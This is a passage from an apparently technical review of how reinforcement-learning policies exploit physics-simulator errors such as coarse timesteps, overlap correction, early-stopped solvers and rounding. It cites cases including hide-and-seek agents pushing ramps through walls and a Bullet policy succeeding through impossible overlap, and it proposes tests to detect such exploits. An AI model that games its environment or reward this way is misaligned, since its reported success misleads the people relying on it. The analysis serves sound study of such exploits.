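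Changing the control step changes the task. Even in a perfect simulator, a policy that acts every 50 ms responds later to a stumble than one that acts every 10 ms. It also can't command a limb to shake as fast, because each back-and-forth cycle takes at least two control steps. According to *Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2022), most policies that output target positions act at 20 to 100 Hz, so their commands can alternate at 10 to 50 Hz at most. The torque policy in that study acts at 200 Hz, so its commands could alternate at up to 100 Hz. A higher control rate may therefore make a high-frequency exploit possible, but it also allows better control, and a higher return alone does not show which of these happened.

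The control step also affects the learning algorithm. Most algorithms discount future rewards by a fixed factor per action. With a factor of 0.95, a reward one second away counts for 36% of its value at 20 actions per second, but for 77% at 5 actions per second, so training at the slower rate gives later rewards more weight. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) trained one-legged walkers at 20, 10, 5 and 3 Hz and adjusted the discount factor for each rate to keep the discount per second roughly the same. Without such an adjustment, a comparison would mix the effect of the control rate with that of a different planning horizon.

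Designers sometimes change the control rate by repeating each action for a fixed number of environment steps. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) list this action repeat among the environment design choices that can make reinforcement learning results brittle, and note that many algorithms treat it as a simple setting. Studies of action repeat therefore provide little evidence about integration error unless the physics step stays the same.

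Even changing only the physics timestep can alter more than the integration error. It can change the contact model, as with MuJoCo's minimum contact time constant, or the rounding, as with the frame-rate effects in the game Quake III. It can also change the reward if it includes contact forces or accelerations.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Fu, He and colleagues (2026) come close to a controlled test in *PhySA*. Their method trains a simulated humanoid to walk smoothly, but its benefit disappeared when they moved from MuJoCo to Isaac Lab. To find out why, they retrained in MuJoCo with a physics step of about 16.7 ms, whereas the standard setup divides each 15 ms control step into five physics steps. With the coarser physics, joint acceleration, their measure of roughness, rose almost fivefold across three training runs.

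Fu and colleagues attribute the rise to brief spikes in acceleration at contact, which the five shorter steps average out and the single long step does not. This could plausibly explain rougher motion, or a rougher measurement of similar motion. The rise is not evidence of an exploit, because the result does not show that the spikes earned the policy any reward, and the method penalizes behaviour linked to high joint acceleration. The control rate slightly complicates the comparison. Fu and colleagues report that it did not change, but a 16.7 ms physics step does not fit into a 15 ms control step, so the match can only be approximate.

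The result does show how strongly a reward can depend on the timestep. If a designer penalizes joint acceleration and then switches to the coarser step without changing the penalty weight, the penalty may become almost five times as large. The policy may then move differently because the reward has changed, even if it gains nothing from the integration error.

A second case comes from a 270-gram walking robot. *Around the World* (2026) describes running a fixed policy in several simulators before putting it on the hardware. When the policy controlled the motors by torque in Isaac Gym, with a physics step of 2 ms (MuJoCo's was 1 ms), the simulation failed badly for the lower leg links, which weigh about 1 gram each. The paper calls the failure an integration artifact and traces it to the way Isaac Gym holds a torque while its contact solver iterates. The researchers avoided it by training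 with position commands.

This failure fits the rule that a coarse timestep causes the largest errors in light parts, but the comparison changed both the physics engine and the timestep, so it can't separate their effects. The artifact also hurt performance, so training would not have favoured it, and designers notice such an error much sooner than one that raises the return.

In the same robot, strong damping prevents the simplest form of energy gain, as it does in many modern machines. A position-controlled joint behaves like a damped spring, because its controller pulls it toward a target angle and resists its motion. *Around the World* reports motor values that give a free leg a natural frequency of about 4.8 Hz and strong damping, if the link's tiny mass is ignored. With these values, even explicit Euler would add energy to the leg only at timesteps longer than about 46 ms, and training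 used 2 ms. The margin would be much smaller for a loose limb, a stiff joint with weak damping, or a flexible part. Policies that command torque directly also lose this protection unless the joint itself has enough friction.

Bao and colleagues state that the integrator type and step size affect stability and energy conservation. This agrees with the mathematics, but they cite no experiment in which a policy exploited either one. Researchers have traced particular strange movements in evolved creatures to particular errors. The reinforcement learning studies here report rougher motion and a failed simulation, but neither result shows that a policy earned a higher return.

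A better experiment would train one policy with coarse physics and another with fine physics, then test both policies under both conditions without further training. Suppose a policy trained at 10 ms earns a return of 1,000 at that timestep but only 400 at 2 ms. The policy trained at 2 ms helps to show whether this drop reflects exploitation or only close tuning to the training timestep. If its return falls just as far at 10 ms, both policies are probably just sensitive to changes in the timestep. If it earns 800 at both timesteps, sensitivity is a less likely explanation, and the first policy probably earned reward at 10 ms that would not be available under accurate physics.

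Both policies would have to act at the same rate, for example every 20 ms, with two physics steps per action in the coarse simulation and ten in the fine one. The contact settings would also have to match, and the reward could not include quantities that change with the timestep, such as peak contact force. Fu and colleagues retrained at a coarser step but did not swap the trained policies between simulations. *Around the World* ran a fixed policy in engines that differed in more than their timestep. The timestep refinement test, which runs a fixed policy at ever smaller timesteps, covers only part of this design but needs no second training run.

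## Why does separating overlapping bodies give a policy free energy?

When a physics engine finds two bodies overlapping, it pushes them apart, and in many engines they keep moving after separating. Their speed depends on how deep the overlap is and how quickly the engine removes it, but not on the work that went into creating it. A body that gets into an overlap with little work can therefore come out with energy that no motor supplied. Cheney's soft robots gained energy this way when they sank into the ground during a long timestep.

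### How bodies come to overlap

Physics engines allow a little overlap on purpose. In *Fast and Simple Physics using Sequential Impulses*, a talk for game programmers, Catto advises accepting overlap because it makes an engine faster and simpler. A small overlap also keeps resting bodies in contact from one step to the next, so a stack of boxes doesn't flicker between touching and not touching.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of research on robot hands, traces deeper overlaps to three stages of the physics step. A body still approaching at speed v moves up to v · h into the other body in one timestep of length h. A soft contact sinks under load by an amount that depends on the stiffness the designer chose. A solver that stops early leaves part of the overlap unresolved. Strong motors make overlaps deeper. If the target position of a robot's finger lies inside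 an object, the joint controller keeps pressing the finger toward it as long as the target stays there.

Some bodies already overlap when the simulation starts. In LIBERO, a set of robot tasks that runs on MuJoCo, Zhou and colleagues found that 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states place objects inside the floor or table, up to 38 mm deep.

An engine usually pushes a body out along the shortest path. Once the middle of a small part has passed the middle of a thin wall, the shortest path leads out the far side, so the engine pushes the part through the wall instead of back the way it came.

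### How fast the engine pushes

The classic correction asks for a separation speed proportional to the depth of the overlap. Engineers call it Baumgarte stabilization. In Catto's version, the speed is

v(bias) = (β / h) · max(0, d − s)

where d is the depth, s is a small overlap that the engine leaves alone, h is the timestep, and β is the fraction of the remaining overlap to remove in each step. Catto recommends a β between 0.1 and 0.3. The engine then applies the impulse

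P = max(0, (v(bias) − v(n)) / k)

where v(n) is the speed at which the bodies are already separating, and k converts an impulse into a change of speed.

Suppose a body lies 20 mm inside the floor, the timestep is 4 ms, β is 0.2 and s is zero. The formula gives a target speed of 1 m/s. One step later, 16 mm of overlap remains, and the target drops to 0.8 m/s. But the body is already moving at 1 m/s, and the maximum with zero in the second formula lets the floor push but not pull. Only gravity slows the body, so it leaves the floor at nearly 1 m/s. Catto's slides list this as unfinished work and note that these impulses shouldn't affect the velocity.

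Engines with hard contact, such as PhysX, can remove the whole overlap within one step (β = 1), while MuJoCo uses a damped spring to remove it over several steps. A body that leaves the floor at speed v rises to a height of v²/2g, where g is gravitational acceleration, so the two methods produce very different heights. The table's values leave out gravity during the removal and, for the spring, are calculated at a constant speed.

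| How the engine removes 20 mm of overlap | Exit speed | Height reached | Energy per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one 4 ms step | 5 m/s | 1.3 m | 12.5 J |
| All in one 16.7 ms step | 1.2 m/s | 7 cm | 0.7 J |
| Baumgarte, β = 0.2, 4 ms steps | 1 m/s | 5 cm | 0.5 J |
| Gradually over 40 ms | 0.5 m/s | 1.3 cm | 0.13 J |

Removing the overlap ten times more slowly reduces the height a hundredfold. A longer timestep also makes the push gentler for a given depth of overlap, but it lets bodies sink deeper into each other.

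Real engines match these figures only roughly. At default settings, Zhou and colleagues measured exit speeds of just over 1 m/s from a 20 mm overlap in both MuJoCo and Bullet, another widely used engine. When they raised Bullet's correction factor to 0.8, the exit speed rose to 10 m/s, more than twice what the formula gives for a 4 ms step.

PhysX can cap the speed at which it separates overlapping bodies, but designers often set the cap too high to matter. *InterPrior* (2026), which trains simulated humanoids to handle objects, uses a cap of 100, presumably in metres per second. At its timestep of one sixtieth of a second, the cap would affect only overlaps deeper than about 1.7 m.

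### How much a policy can gain

The Baumgarte correction adds little energy to an ordinary footstep. A foot that arrives at speed v is at most v · h deep when the engine first detects the contact. Removing that depth in a single time step takes a speed of at most v, so the foot cannot leave faster than it arrived. With a β of 0.2, it leaves with at most a fifth of its landing speed and 4% of its kinetic energy. Even this is an error, because a foot that doesn't bounce should keep none of that energy, and a gait could gain it at every footfall.

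To gain more energy, a policy needs an overlap deeper than one step of free motion can produce. Suppose a gripper pushes a 1 kg block 20 mm into a wall with a force of 100 newtons, doing at most 2 joules of work. If the gripper lets go and the engine clears the overlap in one 4 ms step, the block moves away with 12.5 joules of kinetic energy, at least 10.5 of which came from the engine.

A contact spring that is too stiff for the timestep can multiply a body's energy when it lands. Suppose the spring is undamped with angular frequency ω, the timestep is h, and a body arriving at speed v just misses contact at one check and is v · h deep at the next. With semi-implicit Euler, the spring changes the body's velocity by (hω)² · v in the next step, so the body leaves at ((hω)² − 1) · v. At hω = 1.8, which is within the stability limit of 2 for a permanently attached spring, it leaves at 2.2 times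 its arrival speed and with five times the energy. The stability limit doesn't prevent this because the body leaves before the spring can reabsorb the energy. The soft robots probably gained energy in a similar way, since their long timesteps increased hω for the same contact stiffness. MuJoCo's minimum contact time constant prevents springs this stiff.

### Creatures and agents that used the push

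According to Lehman and colleagues, the block creatures that Sims bred for jumping exploited a bug in the code for collision detection and response. Striking the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way threw them into the air "like super-strong grasshoppers". Sims rewarded jump height, and the creatures could trigger the error reliably because their own joints controlled the collision.

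The account doesn't explain how the error lifted the whole creature. Equal and opposite forces between two body parts can't raise the creature's centre of mass. Either the push drove a limb into the ground, which then pushed the creature up, or the faulty code applied unequal forces. An exaggerated separation speed would be enough to cause the first, while the second would be an ordinary programming mistake unrelated to the formulas above.

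In the best-known case from reinforcement learning, two teams played hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) gave the hiders +1 at each step when all were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and gave the seekers the opposite. Both teams could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place. Over hundreds of millions of games, hiders learned to build forts, seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps far away.

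The paper mentions only briefly that agents exploited inaccuracies in the physics, but press reports give details. According to the technology site Packt Hub, hiders abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers found they could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Thor Benson, who interviewed Baker for a 2019 article in the online magazine Inverse, reports that the agents pushed the ramps through the outside walls at certain angles.

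Both tricks are consistent with how simulators separate overlapping bodies. If an agent presses a ramp far enough into a wall, the simulator may push the ramp out on the other side. This helps the hiders, because seekers cannot climb into a fort without a ramp. An agent wedged between a ramp and a wall overlaps both, and the corrections from their sloping or vertical surfaces can combine into an upward push. However, none of these sources gives the depth of an overlap, the launch speed or the number of games in which the tricks occurred, and none describes a rerun with a smaller timestep or different contact settings. They show that the agents used faulty contact physics to win, but not which part of the contact calculation was at fault.

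Baker and colleagues changed the rewards to keep agents in the play area. Agents lost 10 points if they went too far outside an 18-metre square. Packt Hub reports that without such a penalty, hiders occasionally learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly. In a simpler version of the game, with one fixed room, agents also lost reward for taking an object outside. These penalties discourage escape, but they don't stop a ramp from passing through the wall or a seeker from launching itself upward inside the play area. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, says in its post on the project that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit the environment or the physics engine.

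In box surfing, the most famous trick from this project, seekers climbed onto a box, grabbed it and rode it to the hiders' fort. This worked because the designers let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. The trick didn't depend on overlapping bodies, so more accurate contact physics would not have stopped it.

**Flying robots in PyBullet.** The evidence here comes from forum posts about PyBullet, the Python interface to the Bullet engine. In 2021, tingxfan, in *[Interesting finding] The humanoid can fly in Pybullet*, reported that a simulated humanoid had learned to fly. Its training rewarded curiosity, which usually means reaching situations the agent cannot yet predict, so flight could earn reward just for being unfamiliar. Another user replied that a quadruped trained to jump had also learned to fly. A third described a robot that shot into the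 air whenever it started to fall over, but didn't mention any learning.

Erwin Coumans, who created Bullet, answered that the cause could be a robot hitting its joint limits, excessive forces or torques, or too large a timestep. He recommended lower torques and a smaller timestep, but nobody in the thread reported whether that helped. A joint limit can add energy in much the same way as an overlap, because engines often correct joint errors with the Baumgarte formula too. But if the robots stayed in the air, rather than just jumping very high, pushes between their own parts cannot be the whole explanation, because equal and opposite internal forces cannot hold up a robot that has left the ground.

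### Training with and without overlap

In *Midas*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) compared policies trained in PyBullet with policies trained in their own simulator, also called Midas, using the same learning algorithm and task settings. Midas adds an energy term that rises steeply as two surfaces approach each other, and checks each movement so that no surface can cross another.

The task was to lower a cylinder of radius 35 mm into a container of inner radius 40 mm. A policy set the velocity of the gripper holding the cylinder. The policy earned reward for moving the cylinder down inside the container, and a bonus of 100 to 200 points for reaching the target depth, with more points for finishing sooner. The reward included no penalty for overlap.

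After about 20 rounds of training, the Midas policy succeeded in over 90% of attempts and the Bullet policy in around 75%. Chen and colleagues then ran 200 tests of the policies trained for 30 rounds and recorded where the cylinder ended up in each success. The hole had 5 mm of clearance, so the cylinder would overlap the wall if its centre were more than 5 mm from the hole's centre. All of the Midas successes were within this limit, but 95% of the Bullet successes ended with the cylinder overlapping the wall, which is impossible for solid objects.

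In this case the policy gained space rather than energy, because the simulator allowed it to push the cylinder down off-centre. The Bullet positions were also consistently shifted away from the centre, which suggests that the policy never learned to align the cylinder because it didn't have to.

The comparison doesn't fully establish exploitation. The Bullet policy succeeded less often, so overlap didn't make the task easier overall. Chen and colleagues also tested each policy only in the simulator it was trained in. If they had run the Bullet policy in Midas, a sharp drop in its success rate would have shown that its successes depended on overlap. But it might have slid down the container's funnel and succeeded anyway.

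The result from a tighter version of the task is even harder to interpret. With a clearance of 1 mm, the Midas policy succeeded in 85% of 100 tests and the Bullet policy in 2%. But Bullet surrounds objects with a collision margin, which Chen and colleagues say is fixed at 1 mm. In a separate test without learning, they blame this margin for Bullet's failure to insert a beam into a notch slightly wider than the beam. The Bullet policy may therefore have scored low because the margin made the hole effectively too small, and not because the policy failed to learn.

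### Grasps that sink into the object

A robot hand normally holds an object by friction. Two fingers that each press with force λ can support a weight of up to 2μλ, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If the fingers sink into the object, the engine may also register contacts on several of the object's surfaces. These contacts push in different directions and hold the object in place, so the grip no longer depends on friction alone.

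Chen and colleagues saw an extreme form of this with a scripted gripper in Bullet. One of its jaws went completely through the 2 mm wall of a cup, and the cup stayed on the gripper after the jaws opened. A reward based only on lifting the cup would not have discouraged a policy from using this grasp.

Abuelsamen's survey of 113 methods for training robot hands suggests that nobody knows how often learned grasps depend on overlap. For these methods, any reported depth of overlap between hand and object was measured in a planned or recorded pose, not in the simulated motion that the policy produced. For example, BimanGrasp, which generates two-handed grasps, rejects a grasp if its overlaps add up to more than 1.5 mm, but it checks only the generated pose. The survey also finds no measurement of which of the three causes of overlap matters most in a grasp.

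The problem is nonetheless likely to occur in grasping, because a hand touches a light object at many points at once and holds on for a long time, with each contact close to slipping. *DeVI* (2026), which trains simulated humanoids to imitate generated videos, warns that many simultaneous finger contacts increase the overlap left when the solver stops before converging. Its training penalizes the power used by the hand's joints, which discourages hard squeezing. *InterPrior* instead makes the engine keep bodies slightly apart, and reports that this takes much less computation than a more accurate solver.

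Video is poor evidence of whether simulated bodies overlap. *DeVI* points out that a finger can appear to be inside an object when the simplified collision shapes only touch. The depth of an overlap doesn't prove an error on its own either, because soft rubber fingertips compress on a real robot, and a simulated contact with some give can represent this. A better test would be to record the depth during the grasp, then repeat the same motion with stiffer contacts and see whether the hand still holds the object.

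*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on grasping with sensitive robot hands, reports that policies frequently exploit unrealistic contact physics, typically friction, and then fail on hardware. Some of that unrealistic friction may come from overlap, but it could also come from a badly chosen friction coefficient, which would be a modelling error rather than a numerical one. The researchers trained the hand to catch objects partly because catching avoids the contacts before a grasp, where a policy can learn to exploit the simulator.

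### When the same push ruins a correct action

An unwanted push can also reduce a policy's reward. Zhou and colleagues describe a policy that correctly placed a can in a basket, but PhysX then detected a nonexistent overlap and threw the can out at 22 m/s. This was an accident rather than an exploit, because it turned a success into a failure. In a task that rewarded throwing distance, the same push would raise the return, and the policy could learn to trigger it.

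These errors can also distort training when a policy triggers them by accident. If objects placed near a thin wall often fly away, the policy will tend to avoid that wall, even though placing objects there would work in reality. The policy then looks overcautious, and its return might rise after the designer fixes the physics engine.

*Debugging a new RL manipulation environment* (Frizza, 2026) describes how hard it can be to avoid both deep overlap and violent separation. Frizza was training a simulated arm in MuJoCo to pick up a cube, and had made the gripper's contacts very stiff because it sank too far into objects. Training runs then crashed with invalid numbers, and recordings of the last steps showed the robot's parts intersecting one another. Ending the episode whenever this happened helped, but in the remaining crashes, the gripper squeezed the cube against the robot's base until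 the cube shot out at high speed.

Softer contacts alone would have brought back the sinking. Frizza found that much of the sinking came from the detailed mesh used for the gripper's shape, and replacing the mesh with a plain box worked far better. He also changed the friction settings to reduce slipping. These changes let him return the contact stiffness to its default, and crashes then became rare. The arm still didn't learn to lift the cube until he made its joint controllers less stiff, which reduced the gripper's shaking.

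## Do loose solver tolerances and iteration limits get exploited?

Stopping a constraint solver after a few iterations saves computing time but can leave joints stretched and friction miscalculated. Several experiments have measured these errors, and some are large enough to decide whether a robot walks or falls. There is much less evidence that policies learn to exploit them. None of the studies below trained a policy with few solver iterations and then checked whether its return fell when the solver ran for more.

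### Solving one contact at a time

Suppose a body lands on two contact points that are close together. Let f₁ and f₂ be the pushes from the floor, and v₁ and v₂ the speeds at which the two points move away from the floor after the step. In suitable units:

v₁ = f₁ + 0.9 f₂ − 1.9
v₂ = 0.9 f₁ + f₂ − 1.9

Without any push, both points would move into the floor at a speed of 1.9. The coupling of 0.9 means that a push at one point moves the other 90% as much. The exact answer, f₁ = f₂ = 1, brings both points to rest.

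A Gauss-Seidel solver handles one contact at a time. It picks the f₁ that makes v₁ zero while holding f₂ fixed, then picks f₂ in the same way using the new f₁, and repeats. If a force comes out negative, the solver sets it to zero, because the floor cannot pull. According to *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023), Bullet, PhysX and the older engine ODE adopted this method as their default because it is easy to program and can stop after any pass.

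Starting from zero, the first pass gives f₁ = 1.9 and f₂ = 0.19. Each update turns an error in one force into an error 0.9 times as large in the other, so a full pass multiplies the error by 0.81. After 4 passes, 43% of the initial error in f₂ remains, and the forces are 1.48 and 0.57. After 50 passes, 0.003% remains.

The motion is much more accurate than the forces. After 4 passes, the second point is at rest and the first lifts off at about 5% of its arrival speed. The total force is only 2% too high, but the first point carries far too much of it. If the engine always processes the contacts in the same order, it repeats this bias at every similar landing, so the error is predictable enough for a policy to learn.

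Stopping the solver early is a poor way for a policy to gain energy, though. Without friction or position correction, each solver update either lowers the kinetic energy or leaves it unchanged, so a solve that starts from zero force and stops early removes too little energy but adds none. A policy is more likely to benefit from incorrect friction or loose joints.

### Warm starting and mass ratios

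Most engines reduce the error by warm starting, or beginning each solve with the forces from the previous step. If the load has changed by 10% since then, the initial error is about 10%, and 4 passes reduce it to about 4%. When a robot stands still, the solver refines the same forces with another 4 passes at every step, so they soon converge.

Because a new contact has no stored force, the largest solver errors should occur at landings and when a hand changes its grip. A gait that taps the ground rapidly would produce more of these errors than one with long, steady steps.

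Large mass ratios slow convergence. For two stacked boxes with one contact on each face, the error shrinks in each pass by a factor of

M / (M + m)

where M is the mass of the top box and m that of the bottom box. The factor is 0.5 for equal boxes and 0.81 if the top box is 4.3 times heavier. If it is 100 times heavier, the factor is 0.99, and 61% of the error remains after 50 passes. Similar ratios occur when a heavy robot stands on light feet or light fingers hold a heavy tool.

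Le Lidec and colleagues tested an extreme case, a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 g cube. By the formula above, even 10,000 passes would remove only about 1% of the error. In their test, the solvers that handle one contact at a time reached the 10,000-pass limit without converging and produced unrealistic motion. Methods that solve for all contacts together performed well.

Solvers can also fail in less extreme cases. In *Non-Smooth Newton Methods for Deformable Multi-Body Dynamics*, Macklin, Erleben and colleagues (2019) simulated a stone arch that should support itself. With Gauss-Seidel and similar solvers, the arch eventually collapsed, even with hundreds of iterations.

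### What an unfinished solve gets wrong

| Error | How it can arise | What a policy could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Joints stretch or bend | The joint forces are still too small to hold the parts in place | Longer reach, softer landings, or extra speed when the engine pulls the joint back together |
| Friction is too weak | The solver stops before the friction forces have built up | Gliding or turning without lifting the feet |
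| Friction is too strong | The friction limit depends on a contact force that is still too high | A firm grip or a fast start with little motor effort |
| Contacts stick when they should slide | Friction forces from the previous step stay too high after the load drops | Holding a steep lean, or an object that should slip |

Joints stretch mainly in engines that store each body's position separately and use forces to hold the joints together. MuJoCo describes a robot by its joint angles, so an ordinary joint cannot separate. Macklin and colleagues modelled a flexible beam as 16 rigid pieces of 3 grams each, and Gauss-Seidel-type solvers left its joints too soft even after hundreds of iterations. A policy inserting such a beam into a slot could bend the simulated beam past an obstacle that would stop the real one.

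*An Evaluation of Methods for Modeling Contact in Multibody Simulation*, by Drumwright and Shell, gives the clearest measurement of how a loose solver tolerance weakens friction. They pushed a simulated 1 kg box with a force of 1 newton on a floor where friction could resist up to 0.98 newtons, so the box should barely have accelerated. When they loosened the solver's tolerance from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻², the box slid too far. Their solver, which is not Gauss-Seidel, starts from a frictionless contact, so stopping it early usually leaves too little friction.

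The test is sensitive to the solver tolerance because the push was close to the friction limit. If friction were 10% too weak, the net force on the box would be six times too large. A policy that keeps a robot's feet or fingers close to slipping would be similarly sensitive.

### How the engines compare

Erez, Tassa and Todorov compared MuJoCo with Bullet, Havok, ODE and PhysX in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015). They simulated a robot hand holding a capsule, a falling humanoid, a five-link chain, and 27 loose capsules dropped on the floor. For each engine they computed a reference motion with a timestep of 1/64 ms, then measured how far short runs with longer timesteps drifted from it.

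MuJoCo was the most consistent by orders of magnitude, and PhysX and Havok were the least. MuJoCo was also the fastest on the three jointed systems, but on the loose capsules it ran at 3,600 steps per second, compared with 23,700 for ODE. In the grasping test, the grasp held at timesteps of up to 16 ms in MuJoCo, 2 ms in PhysX, 0.25 ms in ODE and 0.03 ms in Bullet. The test did not include Havok, which had no working joint controller.

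All four engines held the capsule when the timestep was small enough, so numerical error caused the drops. But the study varied the timestep rather than the number of solver iterations (ODE ran 50), so it does not show how much of the error came from the solver. MuJoCo's joint controllers also used implicit damping, which stays stable at longer timesteps, while those for ODE and Bullet used explicit damping. Erez and colleagues acknowledge that they developed MuJoCo, and all of these engines have changed since the study.

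An engine can also be consistent without being realistic, since its results can agree closely at every timestep even when its contact model is inaccurate. Le Lidec and colleagues addressed this by implementing several contact models and solvers in one framework and comparing some of the results with exact solutions.

Some of the errors they found would remain even with unlimited iterations. One common simplification replaces the cone of possible friction forces with a pyramid, which made a sliding cube veer sideways. Another, which MuJoCo uses, makes the contact problem convex and so easier to solve, but lifts sliding objects off the floor. The gap is h · μ · v, where h is the timestep, μ is the friction coefficient and v is the sliding speed. With a timestep of 5 ms, a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a speed of 1 m/s, the gap is 2.5 mm. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial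 on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, name slow creep as another artifact of convex models. A policy could exploit these errors even if the solver had fully converged.

Le Lidec and colleagues also simulated a walking quadruped with a planning controller, which involves no learning. On flat ground with good grip, the choice of contact model and solver hardly affected the robot's speed. On bumpy, slippery ground, the robot's speed soon varied with that choice. The contact models caused part of the difference, but the Gauss-Seidel solver also sometimes reached its iteration limit before converging.

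A newer comparison, in *Kamino* (Tsounis, Maloisel and colleagues, 2026), includes engines that run on graphics processors. It tests the paper's own solver, also called Kamino, against MuJoCo Warp and XPBD, which solves constraints locally, much like Gauss-Seidel. The tests used one robot with simple legs and another whose legs have closed loops of linked parts, which are harder to simulate. Each joint error below is the median over time of the largest violation at any joint.

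| Solver | Joint error, simple legs | Joint error, legs with loops | Samples per second, simple legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamino | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 240,000 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 0.0000002 | 0.025 | 6,100,000 |
| XPBD | 0.006 | 0.005 | 580,000 |

MuJoCo Warp's advantage disappears when the legs contain loops, because it closes each loop with a soft constraint. Tsounis and colleagues warn that the springs in these constraints can resonate and add energy. They also gave the looped robot identical commands for a fixed gait in two versions of the MuJoCo Warp model. The robot walked in the version built outward from the pelvis and fell in the version built outward from the left foot.

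In a friction test, Kamino's developers pushed a box with a slowly increasing force. With XPBD, the box crept before it should have moved, even after they raised the iterations from the default of 2 to 20. With MuJoCo Warp's default settings, the box stuck for too long. Softer contacts corrected the total sliding distance, but the box then sank visibly into the floor. These results come from the developers themselves, although the friction test had an exact solution to compare against.

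### Have policies exploited these errors?

The studies show that these errors exist and affect motion, but not that policies learn to exploit them. The closest candidate is a humanoid that Macklin and colleagues trained to stand up, run and change direction. They noticed that it used the transition between sticking and sliding at its feet to turn quickly. Real feet also stick and slip, so this could be a sound technique. The simulation used 4 outer iterations with 10 inner iterations each, fewer than most of their other examples, and they do not report running the policy with more iterations.

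A policy that Chen and colleagues trained in Bullet to insert a cylinder may also have exploited a solver that stopped too early. When the policy succeeded, the cylinder almost always ended up overlapping the wall. A solver that stops before converging could leave such an overlap, but so could Bullet's gradual position correction. Chen and colleagues did not vary the number of solver iterations, so the cause is unclear.

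Other reported problems involve instability rather than exploitation. XPBD diverged with its default settings on an animated figure with many joint loops, and Frizza's training runs crashed when stiff contacts produced invalid numbers. A crash ends the episode or the whole run, so the agent usually gains no reward from it.

One result suggests that exploitation of solver errors may be a small problem for some robots. Tsounis and colleagues trained a new controller for a two-legged robot in Kamino, and it performed about as well as the original, which was trained in PhysX. If the original had depended heavily on errors in PhysX's solver, the new controller would probably have performed worse. However, the robot has simple legs, and the researchers did not run the original controller in Kamino.

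Such exploits are more likely in simulations of dexterous hands, which make many contacts at once. In Abuelsamen's survey, 54 of 113 methods for these hands use reinforcement learning in simulation, most of them in Isaac Gym, which runs PhysX. Researchers could rerun the trained policies with more solver iterations, without retraining them. Policies whose grasp success dropped sharply would be candidates for closer study.

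### Why a tighter solver is not always safer

More iterations bring the forces closer to the solution of the equations, but the equations may describe a contact that does not exist. In the two-contact example, suppose collision detection reported the second point by mistake. The correct forces are then f₁ = 1.9 and f₂ = 0. The first pass gives 1.9 and 0.19, which is nearly right, but after fifty passes the forces are 1 and 1, and the false contact carries half the load.

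The same can happen when an engine separates bodies that do not really overlap. A loose solve may apply only part of the false push, while a tight one applies all of it. In tests with SimuGuard, a tool for detecting simulator errors, objects flew away faster when the solver ran more iterations.

False or misplaced contacts are hard to rule out. Beker and colleagues cite a study in which Kenny Erleben tested eight methods of generating contact points and found none that was correct in every case.

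Even when the contacts are right, several sets of forces may satisfy the equations. Drumwright and Shell simulated a wheeled robot with a solver that computes an exact solution instead of stopping at a tolerance. The solver put the whole load on one wheel at a time, leaving the other without traction, so the robot could not drive the intended figure of eight. A lower tolerance would not have helped, because the solution already satisfied the equations.

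## Can rounding and overflow be exploited?

Rounding errors in a robot simulator are normally too small to earn a policy much reward. Overflow and invalid numbers are rarer but more dangerous, because a score computed from a broken number can be perfect. The clearest examples of both come from outside reinforcement learning. Players of a video game learned to jump higher by choosing how the game rounded their speed, and an evolutionary search in 1997 earned near-perfect scores from a faulty force calculation.

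### How Quake III players jumped higher

The shooting game Quake III recalculates a player's movement each time the player's computer draws a new image, called a frame. It then rounds the player's velocity to a whole number of units per second. A jump starts at 270 units per second, and gravity should reduce that by 800 units per second every second.

At 125 frames per second, a frame lasts 8 ms, so gravity should reduce the upward velocity by 6.4 units per second in each frame. The first frame takes the velocity from 270 to 263.6, which the game rounds to 264. The next takes it to 257.6, which the game rounds to 258. Each frame therefore removes 6 instead of 6.4, and the effective gravity is 6 / 0.008 = 750. The peak height, v²/2g, rises from 45.6 to 48.6 units.

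One might expect such errors to cancel over a whole jump. Survivor, in *The DEFINITIVE fps physics post cloned*, reposted an analysis from 2000 in which a player called Coriolis explains why they don't. The velocity starts each frame as a whole number, and gravity and the frame length barely change, so every frame repeats the same error. The same calculation for other frame lengths gives these heights:

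| Frame length | Frames per second | Exact loss of speed per frame | Rounded loss | Effective gravity | Jump height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 ms | 91 | 8.8 | 9 | 818 | 44.6 |
| 8 ms | 125 | 6.4 | 6 | 750 | 48.6 |
| 5 ms | 200 | 4.0 | 4 | 800 | 45.6 |
| 3 ms | 333 | 2.4 | 2 | 667 | 54.7 |
| 2 ms | 500 | 1.6 | 2 | 1,000 | 36.5 |

Players' reports fit this table better than they fit Coriolis's advice, which was to choose frame rates where the fractional part of the exact loss is just above one half. The game rounds the loss up at those rates, which makes the jump lower. One player in the thread could make a certain jump at a setting of 125 but not at 170, and said jumps seemed higher at 333.

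The OpenArena Wiki, which documents a free game built on the same engine, also reports that players jump higher at 125 frames per second than at 90, and that jumps under exact physics fall in between. Experiments described there found that exact physics reproduces the jumps at 125 when gravity is about 756 to 758, within about 1% of the calculated 750. (The page prints the upper figure as 768, but the ratio it gives, 0.9475 of 800, corresponds to 758.) The wiki differs from the analysis here in two ways. It says the game rounds coordinates rather than velocities, and that at a gravity of 600 players jump lower at 125 frames per second than at 90, which is the opposite of the calculated result.

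The rounding rule matters as much as the frame rate. According to Coriolis, some builds of the game drop the fraction instead of rounding to the nearest whole number. In those builds, 263.6 becomes 263, so an 8 ms frame removes 7 units per second on the way up and the jump reaches only 41.7 units.

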